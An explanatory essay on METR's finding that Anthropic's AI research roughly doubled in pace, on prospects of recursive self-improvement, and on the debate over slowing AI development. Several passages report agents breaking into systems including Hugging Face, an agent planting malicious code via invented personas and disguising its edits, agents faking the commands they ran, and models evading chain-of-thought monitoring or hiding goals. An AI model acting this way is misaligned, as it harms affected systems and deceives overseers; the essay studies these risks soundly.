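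Researchers' own estimates are higher. Anthropic polled 130 of them in March, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. Such polls warrant caution. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

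Even a real speed-up in one part of the work carries over only partly to the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster but leaves the other 20 as they were. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *k*, the speed-up of the whole is

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

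With *p* at 0.8 and *k* at 10, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, and the slow part's share of the project's time rises from 20% to 71%. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed five. At an AI company, the slow part might be waiting for a training run to finish or deciding which result to believe. Anthropic expects human review of code to become a bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

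### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic's models from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to learn how much faster the whole company had become. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR examined benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test tasks) for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its staff did not try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis but paid it nothing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

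METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that benchmark progress over the past year roughly equalled that of the previous two years.

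The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic maintains. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that models the company never released could take their place on the same timeline. It then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The estimates vary with the method:

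| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

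The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about task difficulty, and most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

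The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the pace of progress. Based on public models alone, a sceptic can argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic developed Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the newer internal models rule this out. METR says only that they make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

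METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the number of calculations that go into training a model) did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure about AI's share. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. (This figure is unrelated to the 80% of code.) If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the causes. One told METR that people now try ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

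Readers cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

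A comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports suggests that the company had not been exaggerating. The public report, released in August, said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

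Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, also defines when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that METR's findings imply Anthropic has already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

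### What a doubling implies

Cotra argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast for progress to double, because their labour is only one ingredient. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four while compute still adds one, algorithms must add three, or three times as much as before. If algorithms had been adding two units to compute's one, they would have to add five, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra rounds the range to between two and three, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.
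2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour when compute for experiments stays on its old course. Doubling the rate then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more labour, and Cotra arrives at a very uncertain figure of about ten times.

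Anthropic's staff gave a similar average estimate in October, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji in informal Slack polls. METR treats this as very loose evidence, while Cotra finds the match surprisingly good.

A simple bottleneck would also fit the same poll. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, research as a whole would run about twice as fast. With this bottleneck, research could run at most 2.2 times as fast until AI took over some of the remaining 45%. Cotra's second step has no such limit, so every further fourfold gain in labour doubles the rate of discovery again, though the third step would offset part of the gain.

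*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration of Anthropic's research over the next year. This is evidence against a low limit on the speedup, but Anthropic redacted the details of the finding.

### Research without people

A company can double its pace while people still direct all of its research. METR found that AI could not yet produce major advances by itself in the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development. Fortune explains that "leading" meant Claude could do most of a given task from a brief instruction, under human supervision.

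The experiments that Anthropic described in June show that AI is strongest at tasks with a fixed goal and an exact score, where it can try many changes and keep the ones that help. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

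Another experiment gave agents more freedom. They had to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The researchers measured the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

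Anthropic also tested judgement. It collected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly.

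Agents have done much worse when they had to plan the research as well. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents received the research questions behind papers that human researchers had submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS but not yet published. The agents had to design experiments, carry them out and judge the results, and the researchers then graded the work. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the rest. They responded poorly to feedback and carried on when an approach had plainly failed. This is consistent with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, whereas these agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

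How much that weakness slows AI's progress depends on how much of the progress comes from new ideas. Anthropic argues that great ideas arrive years apart, and that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude already does this kind of work well, so even a model with poor judgement could speed up progress considerably while people choose the direction. This is a sound reason to expect more acceleration, but it supports the second claim, not the third. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, and that the trend might stop if, for example, chips or electricity run short, or if more training cannot produce some necessary kind of judgement.

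### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

METR's assessment surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote up the inquiry into the OpenAI incident, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such a forecast assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first, which the agents' failures in the NeurIPS study give reason to doubt.

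On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers first and, as a result, the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence of what AI can do when a computer can check the answer, but weaker evidence about AI research, where finding out whether an idea works may take an expensive training run.

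Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, took part in a debate on 27 November that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's estimates differ widely from Patel's, but a 20% chance within little more than two years is still high for a government that has no means of slowing AI down.

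Salvaggio, writing in Tech Policy Press, doubts that the recent gains point to an explosion. He attributes many of them to a training method that rewards a model for answers a computer can check automatically. This method works well for code and mathematics, and METR's estimate mostly covers tasks of that kind, but progress on them does not necessarily bring progress in the other abilities that AI research requires. He also thinks that a closed loop would tend to degrade. Copies of one model share the same training and therefore the same habits, so without new kinds of input they would converge on the same ideas.

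His first objection is the stronger of the two, because METR says of its own work that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks without a clear definition. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method of this kind can raise the pace for a while without starting a feedback loop. The second objection holds for a company that lets its agents run entirely alone, but Anthropic's researchers still supply new questions and directions.

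Others accept that AI is beginning to speed up its own development but object to Anthropic's part in it. On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement calling on people to reject the company's "reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, a co-founder of xAI, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's executives of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that self-improving AI was a competitive advantage. Anthony Aguirre, its president, wanted the company to stop the work immediately and press for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

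METR's findings support part of this charge, since Anthropic was working at twice its earlier pace during the weeks in which Amodei called for a slowdown. They do not show that Anthropic had built a system that improves itself without people. The company had publicly described the work at length in June, when it also said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Tegmark and Aguirre see that position as incompatible with doing the research. Amodei answers complaints of that kind by saying that every company should slow down together.

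Some critics suspect a commercial motive behind the warnings. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". The proposal had appeared days after the company confidentially filed for its listing. A claim that AI is building better AI can attract investors, but that motive does not easily explain a risk report that, in METR's judgement, understated the acceleration.

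### How much time a slowdown would have to buy

If METR is right about Anthropic, the science that the Stanford panelists saw falling behind now has about half as long to catch up with each advance as it had in 2025. Halving the pace of AI development would only restore the time it had then. METR would not have been surprised by progress anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast as before. Returning to the earlier pace would require a cut of about a quarter at the low end of that range and two thirds at the high end.

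A single doubling would at least leave time to react. If the acceleration compounds, a slowdown becomes more urgent and its form matters more. In the earlier example, successive generations of models take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. A percentage cut in speed would lengthen each interval, but the intervals would still shrink towards zero. A fixed wait of two or three months between generations would prevent that. Amodei has proposed a similar wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next. A fixed wait would add little to a 12-month interval but would double or triple one of 1.5 months. It would have to be in place before the intervals became that short, because passing a law can easily take longer than building several such generations.

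The required time also depends on how much AI speeds up safety research. If safety and capabilities research accelerated equally, faster progress would not by itself widen the gap. Anthropic's agents did very well on a safety problem once people had given them a score to improve. But safety researchers often have to work out what to measure, and the agents in the NeurIPS study were poor at that. The balance also depends on resources. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

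## Should AI development be slowed?

Whether AI development should be slowed depends on whether the extra time would prevent more harm than it causes, and on who should make the choice. METR's findings do not settle the question, because faster progress brings the benefits of AI sooner as well as the dangers.

### Safety research is behind

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for slowing down in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay of 6 September. His reasoning comes to this:

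1. Developers cannot yet make sure that a model will act on human values in situations unlike its training, and their best means of noticing when it does not is getting weaker.
2. The more capable a model is, the more harm such a failure can do.
3. Capabilities may keep growing too fast for alignment and monitoring to keep up.
4. Developers should therefore go no faster than their confidence in safety allows.

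The first premise rests on the weaknesses of the two methods developers use to align models. In the first, they reward a model during training for behaviour that fits a set of written principles. This works well on average, but only as far as the training covers the situations the model later meets. In July, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into computers, against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. In the second, developers steer a model towards the well-behaved examples in the text it learned from. Enough later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model learns to twist good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

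OpenAI monitors its models mainly through their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before they answer. The company avoids training models on this reasoning so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki reports that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down.

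Pachocki himself gives the best reply, which is that progress on safety has usually come from progress on capabilities. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only once models reasoned in writing. A company that stopped improving its models might stop making such discoveries. He also thinks the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend computer systems against other AI, and calls this the strongest argument for continuing quickly.

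The first of these points is a stronger objection to a long pause than to a slowdown, since a company that spends longer on each model still gets new ones to study. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, gave a reason to doubt the second point at an HAI event on 9 November, where he spoke with Rob Reich before about 200 people. Grayson (2026) reported the event for The Stanford Daily in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. Coxon argued that attack is easier than defence in biological warfare, so a person with "a dumb model" can still hurt someone who has a smarter one. Better models may protect software, which people can repair within days, without giving the same protection against an engineered disease.

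### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks AI developers need time to find hidden faults in advance, and will probably need to stop and restart several times on the way to superintelligence. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Rodriguez asked him why companies could not simply learn from each incident, as OpenAI would from the one involving Hugging Face. Kokotajlo answered that fixing faults after they appear, as engineers usually do, will fail with AI that understands its own situation. If such a system has goals its developers did not intend, it may recognise this and hide those goals until nobody can correct it, so tests would find nothing wrong beforehand. If people then lost control of a system more capable than themselves, they would not be able to try again.

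How much this argument justifies depends on how likely such a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high figures. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Amodei (10% to 25%).

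Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said it encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism and left unclear what the imagined AI could do. This is a fair objection to treating the figures as measurements, because nobody can observe the frequency of an event that has never happened. An audience that had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5%. The surveys show that many people who know the technology take the danger seriously, but they don't show whether the true figure is 1% or 20%.

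### Time for institutions

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a reason to slow AI development that would apply even if every model were perfectly aligned. Very fast progress would force governments to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings far faster than their institutions can handle. Deliberation and trial and error take time, and without that time societies will settle important questions badly or leave them to whoever controls the technology.

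In July, the AI Futures Project turned this into a proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this detailed scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

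The plan has four principles. Governments buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so outsiders can check the work. Other companies and countries are free to catch up, so no small group controls the most powerful systems. And the parties keep the process reversible by agreeing that, if the deal breaks down, they will destroy the data centres built after it.

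Life under the plan would still change faster than ever before. The economy would eventually double about every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan, a risk he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He considers every alternative worse. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

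The last principle answers the objection that computing power would keep accumulating during any long delay. If the agreement then collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and could be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had waited. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, replies that the objection assumes speed is a major cause of the risk, when what people have learned about alignment may matter more. That is a better answer than the promise to destroy data centres, which a government that had just decided to race would have a strong reason to break.

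Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, asked Coxon whether companies could measure the unemployment a model would cause before releasing it. Coxon thought this would be hard and recommended releasing models in small steps to avoid sudden disruption. Gradual release gives institutions time to react even without a precise forecast, but it does not change the pace of development inside the companies.

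### What delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make the dangers of superintelligence a serious subject, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he gives the most carefully worked argument against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. Delay is therefore justified only if it saves more lives than are lost during it. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may be wise to wait for a better surgeon but could die of the disease while waiting.

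His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. With a probability *x* that it kills everybody at once, building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the same reasoning would accept a risk of at most 33%.

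When Bostrom lets developers choose the date, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves nothing. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His argument therefore counts much more against a decade-long slowdown, as in *Plan A*, than against a slowdown of months near the most dangerous point.

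Supporters of delay reply that people could have most of the benefits without superintelligence. *Close the Gates* (2023) makes this argument and adds that humanity can still build the more powerful systems later, carefully and together. On economic growth, Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and that nobody will enjoy the abundance unless the risks are avoided. Nobody knows whether narrower systems could cure ageing, but if they could, most of the harm Bostrom attributes to delay would disappear.

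### Hendrycks, Hodak and surveillance

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used to favour narrow technical rules. On 18 November, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, he said that companies had blocked such rules for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes his proposal as an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, would be exempt. Companies could still sell access to existing models while they made them more reliable and helped to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

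Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered on the same panel that enforcement would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The argument behind such a warning is that a ban works only if it reaches everyone able to break it. Computers are everywhere, so the authorities would have to watch what everyone does with them, and this surveillance would be a worse danger to freedom than the one it was meant to prevent.

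Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which weakens the premise that everyone with a computer could break the ban. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. Inspecting those centres is more like inspecting power stations than reading people's messages.

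Hodak's warning becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts, however, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips each year. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected somebody to find a method that runs on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced research. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. A pause of a year or two could rely on watching data centres, but an indefinite one might eventually either fail or become what Hodak fears.

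### Whose interests are at stake?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Strict rules favour large companies, which can afford evaluators, lawyers and long waits for approval, and keep out small ones, which often cannot. Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, also suspects that large firms may be promoting fear of extinction partly to keep out competitors. He told Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, that people should therefore be a bit sceptical of that fear.

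Whether a rule protects the leading developers from competition depends on its design. An expensive licence for every developer would protect them. A ceiling on model capability would do the opposite, because the leaders would have to stop while others narrowed the gap. *Plan A* is designed to have this effect. A limit on the rate of progress falls in between, since it preserves the current ranking. Concern about regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to examine each rule and to exempt small developers, but not a general reason to leave the frontier unregulated.

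People on each side question the other side's motives. The investor Michael Burry called the companies' September appeals "self-serving" and said that warnings of danger serve as advertising before a stock-market listing, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Coxon told Reich that the companies want to go as fast as possible and "only give lip service to slowing down" to keep their employees from leaving. Coxon also accused Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of saying only what helps their stock price.

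Huang argued for speed on 15 September, at a conference in San Francisco where Amodei also spoke. His advice was "Run as fast as you can." In his view, a company can keep a product off the market until it knows the product is safe, so it doesn't need a new law and has no reason to slow development before release. That argument holds only if AI can't do harm before it is released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released, so a company that fully followed Huang's advice could have had the same incident.

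### "Rogue" agents and present harms

In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, the technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) calls the debate's use of "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues. A sceptic could go further and argue that the agents were programs in insecure test environments, and that the remedy is better security, which does not require a slower industry. OpenAI's finding that its usual safeguards could have greatly reduced the attacks fits this view.

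Moody's own examples weaken the case for relying on security alone. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, using invented people to persuade a real maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In about 7% of the records that METR and Redwood Research examined from the Hugging Face incident, an agent pretended to run one command while it ran another. Moody admits that it is hard to find other words for such behaviour. Effective access controls would have stopped these agents, whatever one calls them. But ordinary software does not look for a way around such controls and disguise the attempt, so security alone becomes less dependable as agents get more capable.

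Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, thinks AI companies encourage fears of extinction "to avoid discussing actual harms, like autonomous weapons". Van Erven makes a similar complaint about the survey. The argument is that attention and political effort are limited, so harms that are certain and happening now should come first. Lensen instead wants New Zealand to set up an AI institute responsible for both existing and emerging harms. That seems right where the same staff and powers serve both purposes. A slowdown by itself would do nothing about weapons that already exist, though it would give workers more time to adjust to the next models.

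### Facts: what a year's delay must achieve

A small calculation shows how far the dispute depends on the usefulness of extra time. It counts only people alive today, and its assumptions are generous to those who oppose delay:

- The world has 8.2 billion people. With 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million of them die in a year.
- Advanced AI will either kill everybody or end almost all ordinary deaths at once.
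- If developers launch it today, the chance that it kills everybody is 20%, the same as Bengio's estimate.
- A year's delay has no effects other than the ordinary deaths and a change in that risk.

A launch today leaves 8.2 × 0.8 = 6.56 billion survivors on average. If developers wait a year, 8.138 billion people are still alive at the launch, and the result depends on how much safer it has become:

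| Risk after a year's delay | Expected survivors | Compared with launching today |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.51 billion | 50 million fewer |
| 19% | 6.59 billion | 32 million more |
| 18% | 6.67 billion | 113 million more |
| 15% | 6.92 billion | 357 million more |

The two choices are equal when the risk falls to about 19.4%. In general, if *m* is the share of people who die during the delay, *p* the risk today and *d* the reduction in risk, waiting is better when

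*d* > *m*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.76%, a 20% risk has to fall by about 0.6 percentage points, or 3% of its original level. A 1% risk has to fall by about 0.75 points, or three quarters of its original level. Two people who accept the same arithmetic can therefore disagree about policy because only one of them thinks loss of control is likely.

The threshold would be about half as high if successful AI prevented only half of ordinary deaths. Waiting can also expose people to other dangers that superintelligence might have removed, such as engineered diseases. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with these other dangers combined. If a year of delay carried a 0.5% chance of another disaster that killed everyone, the risk from AI would have to fall by about one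 percentage point instead of 0.6.

Nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety. This is the central unknown in economist Li Gan's model of an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Under one policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then carries out the development it postponed. Because its computing power keeps growing, that development takes a smaller share, and the rest can go to safety research. In the model, this policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

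These figures assume that safety research works fairly well. Gan's target requires halving the danger almost six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, so reaching the target takes at least 17 months. Gan allows 30 months for all of development, 12 more than it would take at full speed. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings alone would take at least 34 months, and no policy could meet both the target and the 30-month limit.

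How the company uses the time also matters. One of the AI Futures Project's four options for pacing a company is a temporary pause in which all computing power serves customers. In Gan's model, such a pause produces no safety knowledge, while the existing AI models remain dangerous. The other options are minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, a delay of several months before new models can help with AI research, and a cap of 1% a month on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. Only the cap limits the danger directly, and to enforce it, outside assessors would have to measure a risk on which experts' estimates now differ by a factor of ten or more.

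### Values: who may impose the risk

Better evidence would not settle whether to count people not yet born, whom Bostrom's calculation and the one above both leave out. If future generations count, extinction would mean the loss of far more than 8.2 billion lives, and even a tiny reduction in risk can justify a year's delay. Bostrom chose to leave them out for this analysis, but in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not defend the restriction as the correct view and thinks it may be part of a more complicated one.

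People alive today also have different interests. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch because they may not survive a delay. So do many poor people, who have less to lose. A healthy young person in a rich country can more safely wait until the odds improve. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that most people would not accept a 95% chance, or even a 1% chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He considers it a kind of paternalism to impose that risk on them because a calculation shows they would benefit. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

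The principle of consent also creates a difficulty for those who want to slow down, because a patient who might have lived to see a cure has not consented to the delay. But people who survive a delay can still decide whether to launch, and a failed launch would end that choice for everyone, so it seems reasonable to demand more consent for launching than for waiting. Nobody has organised anything like a vote of the world's population, and Amodei, Altman and a few others continue to make decisions that affect everyone.

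At Stanford, Coxon urged people to press their governments for a slowdown, with a limit on the share of computing power that goes into training, but called political activism "kind of a shame" and "kind of cringe". Reich asked whether he would prefer "a benevolent technocrat in charge to solve all the problems". "Yeah, ideally," Coxon replied. He thought public hostility to AI could help to slow development, but that most of it was for the wrong reasons, such as climate change. Hendrycks was encouraged by the same hostility after the midterm elections, when politicians in Washington began to discuss a pause openly. An argument for a slowdown based on consent, such as Haggstrom's, has to take into account all of those voters' reasons, including the ones Coxon considers wrong.

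## Can one company slow down while its rivals do not?

The Stanford panelists agreed that competition makes it hard for AI companies to slow down, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" gave the same reason for asking the US government to help. Talks between companies could solve the problem if each would rather see everyone slow down than win the race, because each may then only need to be confident that the others will slow down. A company that would rather win will race even if it trusts its rivals.

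### Two games

Suppose two companies each choose between slowing down and racing. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A company that slows down alone gets 0. The numbers are invented, and they stand for everything the company cares about, including safety and profit. The payoff for racing while the other company slows down is not yet specified.

If a company gets 4 by racing alone, the two companies are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. The name comes from a story about two suspects. Whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, but both would do better if they both kept quiet than if they both confessed. If its rival slows down, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

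If racing alone pays only 2, the companies are in a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase a hare alone. The best reply to a rival that slows down is now to slow down too. Let *q* be the probability that the rival slows down. On average, slowing down pays 3*q* and racing pays 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Slowing down is therefore better when

3*q* > 1 + *q*

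which means that *q* must be above 50%.

| The company's choice | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Race (stag hunt) | 2 | 1 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 2) | 2 | −1 |

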